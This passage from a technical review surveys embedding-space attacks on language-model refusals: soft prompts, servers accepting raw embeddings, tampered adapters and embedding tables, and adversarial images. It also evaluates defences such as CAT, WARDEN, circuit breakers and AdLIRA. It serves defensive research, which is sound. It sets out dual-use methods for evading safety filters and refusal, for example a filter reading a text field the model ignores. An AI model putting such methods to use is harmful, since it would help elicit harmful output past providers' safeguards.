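Some methods limit side effects by adapting the steering to the prompt. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a defence that steers towards refusal with a vector s = Δh, calculated from the activation h. Training chooses the matrix Δ so that s is close to zero for harmless prompts. For example, if activations have two numbers, the second is zero for harmless prompts, and s is the second number times the refusal direction, then a harmless activation of (3, 0) gets no push, while a harmful one of (3, 2) gets a push of length 2. As the steering strength increased, the model resisted more attacks and kept its general abilities, whereas models steered with rival methods lost ability as they became safer.

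*AdaSteer* (2025) instead adjusts the strength of two steering vectors according to where the prompt's activations lie. In Saglam and Kalogerias's comparison, it helped with disguised requests but not direct ones.

Both methods are designed to keep safety steering from spoiling harmless replies. A developer with a JSON vector has the opposite problem, keeping harmless steering from weakening refusal, but could similarly switch the vector off for harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues found that a simple linear test could separate harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy in the unsteered models. But an attacker might fool the switch by disguising a request, and steering weakened safety most on disguised requests. In a preliminary experiment, Xiong and colleagues instead mixed harmful prompts into the examples used to compute the compliance vector, which reduced the loss of safety and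 preserved the vector's benefit.

### Soft prompts for harmless tasks

All of these experiments intervene on activations, so they don't test whether a soft prompt learned for a harmless task weakens refusal. It might, because training on harmless examples doesn't penalise the loss of refusals. The same is true of fine-tuning, and Xiong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on ordinary, benign data weakened a model's safety. A soft prompt that makes replies begin with a fixed format could also displace the openings that shallow alignment depends on.

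On the other hand, a soft prompt acts through the input, like a written prompt, and written prompts had comparatively mild side effects in Yang and colleagues' tests. Training can also protect refusal when the loss includes it, as Zheng and colleagues' learned safety prompts show.

A direct test would be to train soft prompts on several harmless tasks, then give the model harmful requests with each soft prompt in place. Comparing the results with those from written instructions for the same tasks would separate the effect of the learned embeddings from that of the task. Comparing them with results from random embeddings of the same sequence length would help detect general disruption to the model.

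## Who can reach the embeddings

Images, shared files, and servers that accept embeddings also let people influence a model's embeddings, with more control than typing into a text box but less than running a downloaded model.

### Downloaded models

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware fully controls the embeddings, and nobody else inspects the prompt, so they don't need to disguise an attack. All of the attacks on refusal covered so far took place under these conditions.

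Someone who has the model's weights could also fine-tune it, which may remove refusals more thoroughly. For them, an embedding-space attack mainly adds convenience. It leaves the weights unchanged, and they can apply it to some requests and not others. The learned rows are also easy to store and share. Twenty rows of 4,096 numbers take about 160 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 gigabytes. But many people fine-tune with LoRA adapters, which store changes to the weights in compact files and have much the same advantages. The attack is most useful to someone who can supply embeddings but can't change the weights, such as a client of certain servers.

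An attacker can't make an open model do more than it is capable of. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, Epoch AI, May 2026) reports that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and puts the leading open model 93 days behind on December 3. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka notes that companies may have had stronger models in private before releasing them.

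The leading open models are also much larger than most of the models in the attack studies. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model in Raschka's comparison, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.2 terabytes, far more than a home computer can load, and computing gradients takes even more memory. Attacking such a model this way therefore requires owning or renting a large server, even though anyone can download the model.

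### Servers that accept embeddings

Some serving software lets a client send embeddings to a model that runs on someone else's machine. One example is vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, which accepts embeddings only if the operator enables the option. According to vLLM's manual page *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the model can process embeddings that match no token in its vocabulary.

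A vLLM client can then send embeddings through either the completions interface or the chat interface. In the completions interface, the client can supply every row of the prompt, including the developer's standing instructions and the markers that separate the speakers. In the chat interface, the client puts blocks of embeddings inside messages and the server adds the markers. This is slightly more restrictive because the client can't alter the markers, which may affect refusal more than the request's wording does. The client can still change the rows of the request or add a learned block after it.

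NVIDIA offers the same feature in two serving products, Dynamo and NIM. In Dynamo, the option is off by default. If a request contains both text and embeddings, Dynamo uses the embeddings and ignores the text, according to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*. A filter or log that reads only the text field would therefore check or record a prompt that the model never received. NIM doesn't allow a request to contain both, according to its own *Prompt Embeddings* page. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describes the option for Amazon's chips, and gives the example of an image or retrieved document that a separate system has already converted into embeddings.

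NVIDIA also recommends the feature for privacy. In the NIM design, a proxy converts the user's text into embeddings and sends those to the server. This hides little if the embeddings come straight from the model's embedding table, because the server's operator can look up each one's token. Keeping the text private would require altering the embeddings so that this lookup fails.

No published embedding-space attack appears to have used one of these servers. Still, a model given the same matrix computes the same probabilities, wherever the matrix came from. If the server runs a public model, the attacker can prepare the embeddings on their own copy. Clients of a private model still need its embedding table, or something compatible, to produce valid prompts. A client with the table could try the random noise of Dubey and colleagues, which requires no gradients.

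### Software flaws and influence on behaviour

According to the vLLM manual, operators should enable prompt embeddings only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server. The security advisories on the feature also concern software failure.

The best-known flaw involves sparse matrices, which are stored as a list of nonzero entries and their positions. If the server doesn't check these positions, an entry with a position outside the matrix can make it overwrite unrelated memory. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a November 2025 record in the US government's database of software flaws, warns that this could crash vLLM and might let an attacker run code on the server.

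The repair took several attempts. The first record lists the flaw as patched in version 0.11.1, but according to a later NIST record, dated June 2026, that fix only switched the feature off by default. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. According to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, the check could be bypassed until version 0.26.0. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) describes a related flaw that let a client crash the server by sending image embeddings of the wrong shape, even if the model wasn't meant to accept them.

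Someone who exploits these flaws attacks the computer, and the numbers don't have to affect the model. An embedding-space attack targets the model with a valid matrix, which a fully patched server processes as intended, so checks on shape and position can't stop it. Size limits don't help much either. Dynamo rejects embeddings above 10 megabytes, but that allows about 600 rows of 4,096 32-bit numbers, and one row can be enough for an attack.

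On a badly exposed server, an attacker may be able to replace the model's weights or load a LoRA adapter, and would then have little reason to attack through embeddings. vLLM's *Security* guide lists a weight-update endpoint that the server's API key doesn't protect. It also tells operators not to let untrusted clients load LoRA adapters.

### Files that other people made

A person who only types text can still be running a model on embeddings that someone else chose. People share soft prompts and modified models as files, and installing one gives its maker some control over the model's input embeddings.

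Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe the equivalent threat for adapters. An attacker publishes a tampered adapter on a sharing platform and waits for others to download it and merge it into their models. The attacker doesn't need access to those users' machines or training data. A soft prompt could spread the same way, and it might do its advertised job while weakening refusal. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed this combination with tampered steering vectors but didn't test soft prompts.

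An attacker can also alter the model's embedding table. Changing a token's row affects every prompt that contains the token, for every user. The user types ordinary text, the tokenizer works normally, and the lookup returns the altered row.

An inspector who decoded the prompt with the altered table would miss this change, because every embedding in the prompt would match a token exactly. Comparing the table with the publisher's copy would reveal it. A soft prompt usually has no such reference copy, and its nearest tokens may have nothing to do with its effect, so the user has to trust the maker or test how the model handles harmful requests with the soft prompt in place.

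Such tests are worthwhile even if the maker is honest. Li, Liu and colleagues found that training on entirely benign examples could weaken the safety of aligned models. They also found that some weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models had less effect on modern ones. How dangerous a file is may therefore depend on the model it is used with.

### Images and audio

Models that accept images give ordinary users indirect control over some rows of X. An encoder network turns the image into rows of the same width as token embeddings, and the model processes them along with the rows for the text. The image rows don't come from the embedding table and aren't rounded to the nearest token, so a user can change them slightly by changing the pixels slightly.

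Let v be the list of pixel values and g the encoder, so that the image contributes the rows E = g(v). An attacker can minimise the usual loss, −log p(y | E, X), by changing v. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

∇_v L = Jᵀ ∇_E L

where J records how fast each number in E changes with each pixel value. This is the gradient used against embeddings, carried one stage further back. An adversarial image therefore works much like a soft prompt whose rows have to be ones that the encoder can produce. That is a real restriction, but images leave plenty of room. One of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, about four times as many numbers as a 20-token prompt with rows of 4,096.

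*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that altered images could make multimodal models produce harmful output when text attacks were still too weak to break aligned models reliably. Brute-force search also found some adversarial texts that the existing attacks had missed, so Carlini et al. concluded that a failed attack doesn't prove a model safe. They conjectured that better text attacks might achieve the same control as images, and GCG soon partly confirmed this.

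Qi and others also attacked models through images in 2023. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) cites their work alongside that of Carlini and colleagues and attributes the weakness to the high dimension of images. Fort gave the same explanation for embeddings.

More recent work suggests that one image can work for many requests. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimised a single synthetic image to make models begin their replies by agreeing to the request. On SafeBench, a set of harmful requests, the image succeeded up to 93 percent of the time, well above the text-only universal prompts they compared it with. It plays the same role as the shared block of Schwinn and colleagues, but any user who can upload a picture can use it.

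The attacker still needs a model's weights to compute the gradients used to make the image. The image can work on a closed model only if it transfers, meaning it works on a model it was not optimised against. Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised images on several models at once and report some success on unseen architectures. But the 93 percent figure is for the most vulnerable models, so it doesn't indicate how often an image would work on a commercial product released since.

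Audio usually enters a model through an encoder too, so the same reasoning applies, but these experiments used images and don't show how well an audio attack would work. Some servers let clients skip the encoder. The limits in vLLM's security guide cover image, audio and video embeddings that clients supply directly, which can include rows that an encoder couldn't produce.

### Turning embeddings back into text

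An attacker can't send a matrix of embeddings through a text-only interface. They can find embeddings that work on an open model, replace each one with its nearest token and send the resulting string, but the replacement usually ruins the attack.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why, since the point (0.8, 0.8) gets an answer but its nearest token, at (0, 0), gets a refusal. Converting a sub-lexical change to tokens returns the original prompt. The rows of a soft prompt become real tokens, but those tokens may not have the same effect, and each gives far less control than a learned row.

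Tokens may still give an attacker enough control. Each carries about 17 bits, so twenty carry about 340, and getting past a refusal probably takes fewer. The success of GCG shows that suitable strings often exist, but rounding an embedding matrix that works to the nearest tokens rarely produces one.

An attacker can therefore make the search favour embeddings that still work after rounding to real tokens. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) added a penalty that pulls the learned embeddings towards the average of all token embeddings, where most real tokens cluster. They then replaced each learned embedding with its nearest token. The table shows the percentage of 200 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, by the stricter of their two thresholds for harm. The first column gives results for the method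 of Schwinn and colleagues, apparently after the same conversion.

| Model | Embeddings learned without the penalty | Embeddings learned with the penalty | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 31.5 | 10 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14 | 48 | 21 |
| Falcon 7B | 13 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 60.5 | 45 |
| MPT 7B | 17 | 42 | 42 |

Schwinn and colleagues reported a 100 percent success rate on Llama 2 when attacking the embeddings directly, counting any success during the search. The two studies scored answers differently, but that alone probably doesn't explain a drop to 5 percent. The penalty recovered part of the loss. With it, the attack did better than GCG on three models and matched it on the other two. The Mistral result is hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include unattacked models, and Dubey and colleagues found that a Mistral model of this size answered nearly every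 harmful request without an attack.

An attack can lose further effectiveness when its string is sent to a different model. A matrix can't transfer directly between models with embeddings of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the same numbers generally represent different things in each model. Text doesn't have this problem, but a string that exploits the details of one model may have no effect on another. Chacko and colleagues report that their attack transfers, but they worked with five open models of about 7 billion parameters, which are a poor guide to current commercial products.

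### When an unchanged prompt matters

Several methods change the embeddings without changing the decoded prompt. This matters in practice only if one party supplies the embeddings and another inspects the decoded text. An attacker who runs the model themselves has no inspector to deceive, and one who uses a text interface can't send the altered embeddings.

Different parties hold the two roles when a server accepts embeddings and decodes them for a safety filter. The same is true in NIM's design, which puts a proxy between the user and the server. Whoever controls the proxy could change the embedding rows while the user sees only the original text. If the server then decoded the changed rows, it might recover the original text and detect no problem.

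Even in these cases, an attacker who alters a harmful request's embeddings without changing the decoded text hides only the manipulation. The text is still a harmful request, so a filter that blocks such requests would block it. The method would mislead an inspector who lets harmful requests through because they expect the model to refuse them.

A more deceptive attack would decode to an innocent question but draw out a harmful answer. Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts suggest this might be possible, but their tasks were harmless, and the soft prompts did not have to stay in the nearest-token regions of the text that described the real task.

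### Checks that a service can make

The simplest safeguard is to accept only text, not raw embeddings. This blocks direct embedding attacks through the prompt, but clients can no longer reuse stored embeddings or connect their own encoders.

If clients need only stored text embeddings, the server can require each row to match a row of its own table, with a small allowance for rounding. An altered prompt would then fail the test. The server could also replace every row with its nearest token and run the model on the result. For Llama-3.1-8B, comparing one row with all 128,256 tokens takes about

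128,256 × 4,096 ≈ 525 million

multiplications. The model itself performs roughly 8 billion for each token, so the check would add less than 7 percent to the cost of reading the prompt.

Nearest-token replacement removes both sub-lexical attacks and sub-lexical safety steering. It would restore the prompts that Saglam and Kalogerias set out to fix, and turn most of Zheng and colleagues' learned safety prompts back into their starting text.

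A provider that does its own steering can avoid this conflict by replacing the client's rows before steering. The conflict remains if a customer or proxy steers the embeddings before they reach the server, because the provider can't tell from the numbers alone whether someone changed them to make the reply safer or more harmful. Nearest-token replacement would also interfere with rows altered for privacy.

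Replacing each embedding with the nearest token embedding doesn't work for images either, because an image encoder's embeddings aren't supposed to match tokens, and rounding them would destroy the picture. A service can check the model's reply instead. An output filter works the same way however the attack arrived, but it will miss harmful replies that its classifier doesn't recognise. None of these checks protects a downloaded model, because the person running it can leave them out.

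## Training models to withstand embedding-space attacks

A developer can defend a model by adjusting the prompt while it runs, or by attacking the model during training and teaching it to refuse despite the attack. Researchers call the second approach adversarial training, or continuous adversarial training when the attack changes embeddings instead of text. They first used the continuous version on BERT and similar models, mostly to improve accuracy. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to chat models that should refuse harmful requests.

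### An attack inside each training step

Training of this kind nests one step inside another. The inner step takes the embeddings X of a harmful request and searches for the change δ that does the most damage. The outer step updates the weights θ so that the model behaves well on X + δ. In symbols, training looks for

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, X + δ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every row i

where L is a loss that is high when the model behaves badly and E is the average over the training requests. The radius ε is the furthest that the attack may move any row. Without this limit, the inner step could turn a harmful request into the embeddings of a harmless one, and the model would learn to refuse both.

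For chat models, the inner step makes a chosen harmful answer as likely as possible. The outer step then minimises

−log p(refusal | X + δ) + log p(harmful answer | X + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The last term is computed on a separate set of ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful. Without it, the model could lower the loss by refusing everything.

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the model refuses a request at (0, 0) because the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative. With a radius of 1, the inner step finds the point (0.71, 0.71), where the score is 0.41 and the model answers. If training changes the score to x₁ + x₂ − 2, the worst score within the radius becomes −0.59, so the model refuses everywhere inside it. But an attacker who moves the embedding by 1.5, outside the radius, can still reach a score of 0.12 and get an answer. The change also makes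 the model refuse a harmless token at (2, −0.5), whose score drops from 0.5 to −0.5. The term for ordinary prompts penalises this refusal and pushes training towards weights that treat the two tokens differently.

Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. They set the radius to between 5 and 30 percent of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. They also tested a variant, CAPO, that needs no ordinary conversations. CAPO trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer by a fixed margin more than the original model does. Overshooting the margin raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

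The inner step takes much less computation when the attacks are on embeddings instead of text. R2D2, an earlier method introduced with HarmBench, trains against text attacks computed by GCG. Each of these attacks takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 20 for an embedding attack in CAT. Over all of training, R2D2 needed about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT.

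### Results against text-based attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable attack prompts with a genetic algorithm. The table shows attack success rates in percent before and after training. It also shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, and the percentage of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

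| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 5.76 → 4.58 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5 → 90 |
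| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5 → 95 |

Training helped a great deal against GCG and AutoDAN on every model. Against PAIR's persuasive prompts, CAT didn't help Phi-3-mini and helped Mistral only a little. The test used 40 requests, so each one changes the result by 2.5 percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little.

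Every trained model wrote worse open-ended answers. Phi-3-mini with CAT also refused about a third of a set of harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that had the same grammar as the harmful requests in training. Zephyr trained with R2D2 did much worse, answering only 42.5 percent of them. It would refuse to tell a story when ordered to but agree to explain bomb-making when asked politely, apparently because it had learned to refuse imperative sentences. Xhonneux and colleagues also rephrased their harmful requests politely and found that models trained with CAT still resisted most of them, with attack success rates of zero on Zephyr and 15 percent on Mistral.

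### Why embeddings that match no text can help

It isn't obvious that this training should help against text attacks, because they lie outside the region it covers. Replacing one token with another usually moves a row much further than the training radius, and GCG adds new rows instead of moving existing ones.

The embedding attacks seem to cause the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but without the attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resisted embedding attacks and how well they resisted GCG. But the reported p-value, 0.0075, is what a correlation of this size would have with only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

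One possible explanation is that both kinds of attack disturb the same later computations, such as those that produce the refusal direction. Training that protects those computations from one kind of attack would then protect them from the other. This is a conjecture, and neither experiment measured the models' internal computations.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation for a much simpler model. Their prompt consists of N worked examples of a linear regression problem, each an input x with its answer y, followed by a new input whose answer the model has to predict. A matrix W turns each input into an embedding, and a single layer of simplified attention makes the prediction. During training, an attacker may move each example's embedding by up to ε. At test time, the attacker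 instead changes the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained matrix W, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The O notation leaves out constant factors. A larger training radius increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. In this setting, training against changes to the embeddings therefore gives a better guarantee against changes to the inputs.

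The guarantee is weak when the radius is small. If ε equals σ_min, the fraction is half of what it would be at ε = 0. If ε is a tenth of σ_min, the fraction is only about 0.01 percent smaller than at ε = 0, because of the fourth power. The second term doesn't shrink with the radius. The singular values come from the trained matrix, so they may also change with the radius, and the formula alone doesn't prove that a larger radius lowers the bound. A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error.

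The model also leaves out most of what makes the question hard for language models. It has one layer, with no softmax or feed-forward network, and it outputs a number, so it can't represent refusals or a choice between answers. Its raw inputs are continuous vectors, which W maps smoothly to embeddings, so a small change to an input makes only a small change to an embedding. Text attacks replace or add whole tokens, and the theorem gives no reason why training on perturbations within a small radius should help against them. Fu and Wang also had to replace the training loss with a simpler upper bound to get an exact solution.

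### A penalty on the embedding table

The bound suggests that the embedding matrix should have neither very large nor very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread to CAT and called the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests, attacking each model five times per request and averaging the results. To measure usefulness, they had a judge model compare each model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, correcting for length. The table gives the success rate of GCG and the share of comparisons that the model won, in percent.

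| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Wins, original | Wins, CAT | Wins, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
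| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

In Fu and Wang's study, ordinary CAT reduced Mistral's share of wins from 91 to 16 percent. In the study by Xhonneux and colleagues, it lowered Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than four points. Fu and Wang trained different parts of the model and used a newer version of Mistral, which may explain some of the gap. A multiple-choice score can also fail to reveal damage, since the test usually runs without the chat format in which the model learned to refuse.

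The results for ER-CAT are mixed, though Fu and Wang conclude that it gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. It made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful but slightly more vulnerable to most attacks. On Llama 3.1, usefulness fell by 16 points, and the success rate of BEAST, another text attack, rose from 4.4 to 9 percent.

ER-CAT also gave the safety part of the loss one fifth of the weight it had in CAT. A lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral became more useful and less robust. Fu and Wang varied the strength of the new penalty and found little effect, but they didn't test the lower weight without the penalty. The experiments therefore can't show that the singular values matter.

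### Giving more weight to difficult attacks

CAT and CAPO average the loss over all attacked requests, so a few that the model handles badly may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give those requests more weight. In their method, WARDEN, a request with loss ℓ gets a weight proportional to

exp(ℓ / τ)

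where τ controls how uneven the weights are. If two requests have losses of 1 and 3, then with τ = 10 they get 45 and 55 percent of the weight, which is almost an ordinary average. With τ = 1 they get 12 and 88 percent. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 40 harmful requests. They averaged the success rates of direct requests, handwritten attack prompts, AutoDAN and GCG. With CAPO on Mistral 7B, reweighting lowered the average success rate from 44.1 to 20.6 percent, and the model still answered 95 percent of harmless requests. On Zephyr 7B the average fell from 22.6 to 12.1 percent, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5 to 47.5 percent. Some of the gain on Zephyr may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

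The method also improved models that already resisted most attacks. Zephyr's average attack success rate was 1.25 percent with MixAT, which trains on text and embedding attacks together. Reweighting lowered it to zero without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The difference is two successful attacks in the whole evaluation, if each attack counts once per request.

WARDEN's performance depends heavily on how it sets τ. In a separate test on Mistral, one fixed setting gave an average success rate of 53.6 percent, which is worse than CAPO without reweighting.

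### Attackers with and without a limit

The tests of ER-CAT and WARDEN used only text-based attacks. Such tests may be enough for a service that accepts only text, but an attacker who can supply embeddings directly has no reason to keep perturbations within the radius used in training.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that their trained models resisted embedding attacks within the radius better than the originals did. When they removed the limit, the attack's loss fell to zero on every model, so the attack could make each one produce the harmful target.

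They present the unlimited attack as a check on their own evaluation. A defence can look strong because it makes gradients useless to the search, even though the harmful points are still there. If the attack succeeds without the limit, the gradients still work, so the better results within the radius are more likely to be real. That success also shows that the model remains vulnerable to an attacker who can go beyond the radius.

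CAT trains models only against perturbations within its radius, which was at most 30 percent of the length of the embeddings. Dubey and colleagues broke refusals with larger noise, of about 40 percent or more. A larger radius would cover more perturbations but make the model less useful, according to the main text of Xhonneux and colleagues' paper. An appendix describes the opposite trend, so the exact relation is unclear. Seven versions of Gemma trained with different settings ranged from very robust but useless models to models that were slightly more useful than the original and easier to attack.

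It may be impossible to train a useful model to resist every unrestricted attack. A single embedding can dictate so much text that an attacker can probably dictate at least the opening of a reply from any model that responds to its embeddings at all. Training might still teach the model to switch to a refusal after that opening.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, even within the radius. Its inner step is a short gradient search that can miss the worst point, so good results show only that particular searches failed to find a successful attack.

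### Early claims about internal representations

Two other methods from 2024 train on the model's internal activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two functions, f from the text to the activations at some layer and g from those activations to the output. Its inner step changes the activations between f and g, again within a fixed radius, and its outer step trains the model to behave well despite the change. The attack doesn't require finding a prompt that would produce the changed activations. As with bounded attacks on embeddings, the training doesn't directly cover larger changes.

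*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model so that its activations on harmful material point in a different direction from the original ones, while its activations on ordinary material stay the same. The training doesn't search for attacks, and it is meant to disrupt harmful answers however the attacker elicits them. The paper applied the method to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and tested the resulting models with several attacks, including one on the input embeddings.

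That embedding attack succeeded on 15.7 percent of requests with one model and 9.6 percent with the other. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported 100 percent on both, using an improved version of the same attack. The earlier rates were low more because the attack was weak than because the defence was strong. The paper adds that the vulnerability isn't unique to this defence and advises caution about any claim of high robustness to unrestricted embedding attacks. Many published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

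The reassessment notes that unrestricted embedding attacks are unrealistically strong as a test of closed models and matter mainly for open ones. It doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless against text attacks.

### Making a harmful instruction look like one the model refuses

Easley and Farquhar's method, Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA), aims to change how the model represents an instruction. The developer starts with a plain harmful request that the model refuses, and pairs it with the same request plus a known trick that gets an answer. Training then makes the model respond to the disguised request as it originally responded to the plain one:

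loss = KL(original model on the plain request ‖ trained model on the disguised request)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed over the tokens of the reply. A second loss of the same form keeps the model's behaviour unchanged on requests without the trick.

A model could satisfy this loss by learning to switch to a refusal at the last moment. To discourage that, Easley and Farquhar block the gradients that would change the weights through the reply's positions. Training then affects the reply mostly by changing how the model processes the instruction.

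The adversarial version, AdLIRA, adds an attacker inside the model. It divides the layers into thirds and first trains the middle third to treat disguised requests like plain ones. It then trains the first third to produce new representations of harmful requests that get past this defence, and alternates between the two steps. This inner attack isn't bounded by a radius, but it is limited because it has to work through one set of weights shared across many requests, and because the model must still handle harmless requests.

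The table gives attack success rates in percent for three models. The embedding attack could change every number in the embeddings of the request. PEZ is a text-based attack that also uses gradients but rounds its embeddings to real tokens. Gradient difference is a simpler method that lowers the probability of harmful answers and raises that of harmless ones.

| Training | Embedding attack, Gemma 2 2B | Embedding attack, Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack, Llama 3.1 8B | PEZ, Gemma 2 9B |
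|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 86.9 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 89.8 | 93.9 | 57.8 | 44.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 52.3 | 93.7 | 65.6 | 22.2 |
| LIRA | 18.1 | 75.0 | 40.6 | 19.0 |
| AdLIRA | 9.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 1.5 |

AdLIRA did best in every column. On the two larger models, it caused no refusals of harmless requests and hardly lowered MMLU scores, though Fu and Wang's results suggest that MMLU can miss damage to open-ended answers. On Gemma 2 2B, it lowered the MMLU score by 5.9 points, and the model refused 3.1 percent of harmless requests.

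The PEZ result is impressive because Easley and Farquhar strengthened the attack, allowed it ten tries per request and had people judge the answers without knowing which method produced them. They left out attacks that paraphrase the request because they judged the successes they saw to be mostly marginal and less useful to an attacker. PAIR, the attack that CAT often failed to stop, is one of these. The training and test requests also came from the same collection, so the test doesn't measure how well the defence works on other kinds of request.

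### What a restricted attack can establish

Easley and Farquhar also included AdLIRA in their tests that limited the attacker to a share of each embedding. On Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA stopped more attacks when the attacker controlled the whole embedding than the other defences did when the attacker controlled one thirty-second of it. One thirty-second is still 112 of the 3,584 numbers in each embedding, or 2,240 numbers for a 20-token request.

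But "full control" is misleading. Although the attacker could change every number, the search in all of these attacks ignored gradient components below a small threshold at each step. According to an appendix, embedding attacks without this restriction "essentially always succeed against all methods", which includes AdLIRA. The rates in the table therefore apply only to attacks with the restriction.

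This restriction is a particular problem when comparing defences, because training can change the size of the gradients. Suppose the threshold is 2, and training reduces the slope along every number from 3 to 1. Before training, the search follows the slopes and finds a harmful answer. Afterwards, it treats every slope as zero and never moves, even if the harmful point is still in the same place. An attacker who kept the small slopes and took longer steps could still reach that point. Easley and Farquhar don't report how large the gradients were in their trained models, so it is unclear how much of AdLIRA's advantage comes from weaker gradients and how much from fewer harmful points.

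They describe the threshold as a minimum step size and point out that it is tiny compared with the distances between tokens. But the threshold applies to the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes, and not to the distance the embedding moves, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Easley and Farquhar chose this restriction because limiting distance seemed pointless. In the successful unrestricted attacks they examined, the changed embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the originals. Harmful points therefore lay close to the original prompts, as Li and colleagues also found for models without special defences. Easley and Farquhar don't say which trained models this check covered. If it included AdLIRA, the defence left harmful points close to the original prompts but made them harder to find.

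Making successful attacks harder to find has some value. All the methods were tested against the same restricted search, and AdLIRA hampered it most. That could matter against an attacker who has to estimate gradients from a model's replies, because noise hides small gradients first. The test provides little evidence about an attacker who has the weights and can compute exact gradients, although the paper's main text presents the attack as an upper bound on what an attacker can do. Such an attacker could also remove the defence by fine-tuning, which Easley and Farquhar acknowledge their method doesn't prevent.
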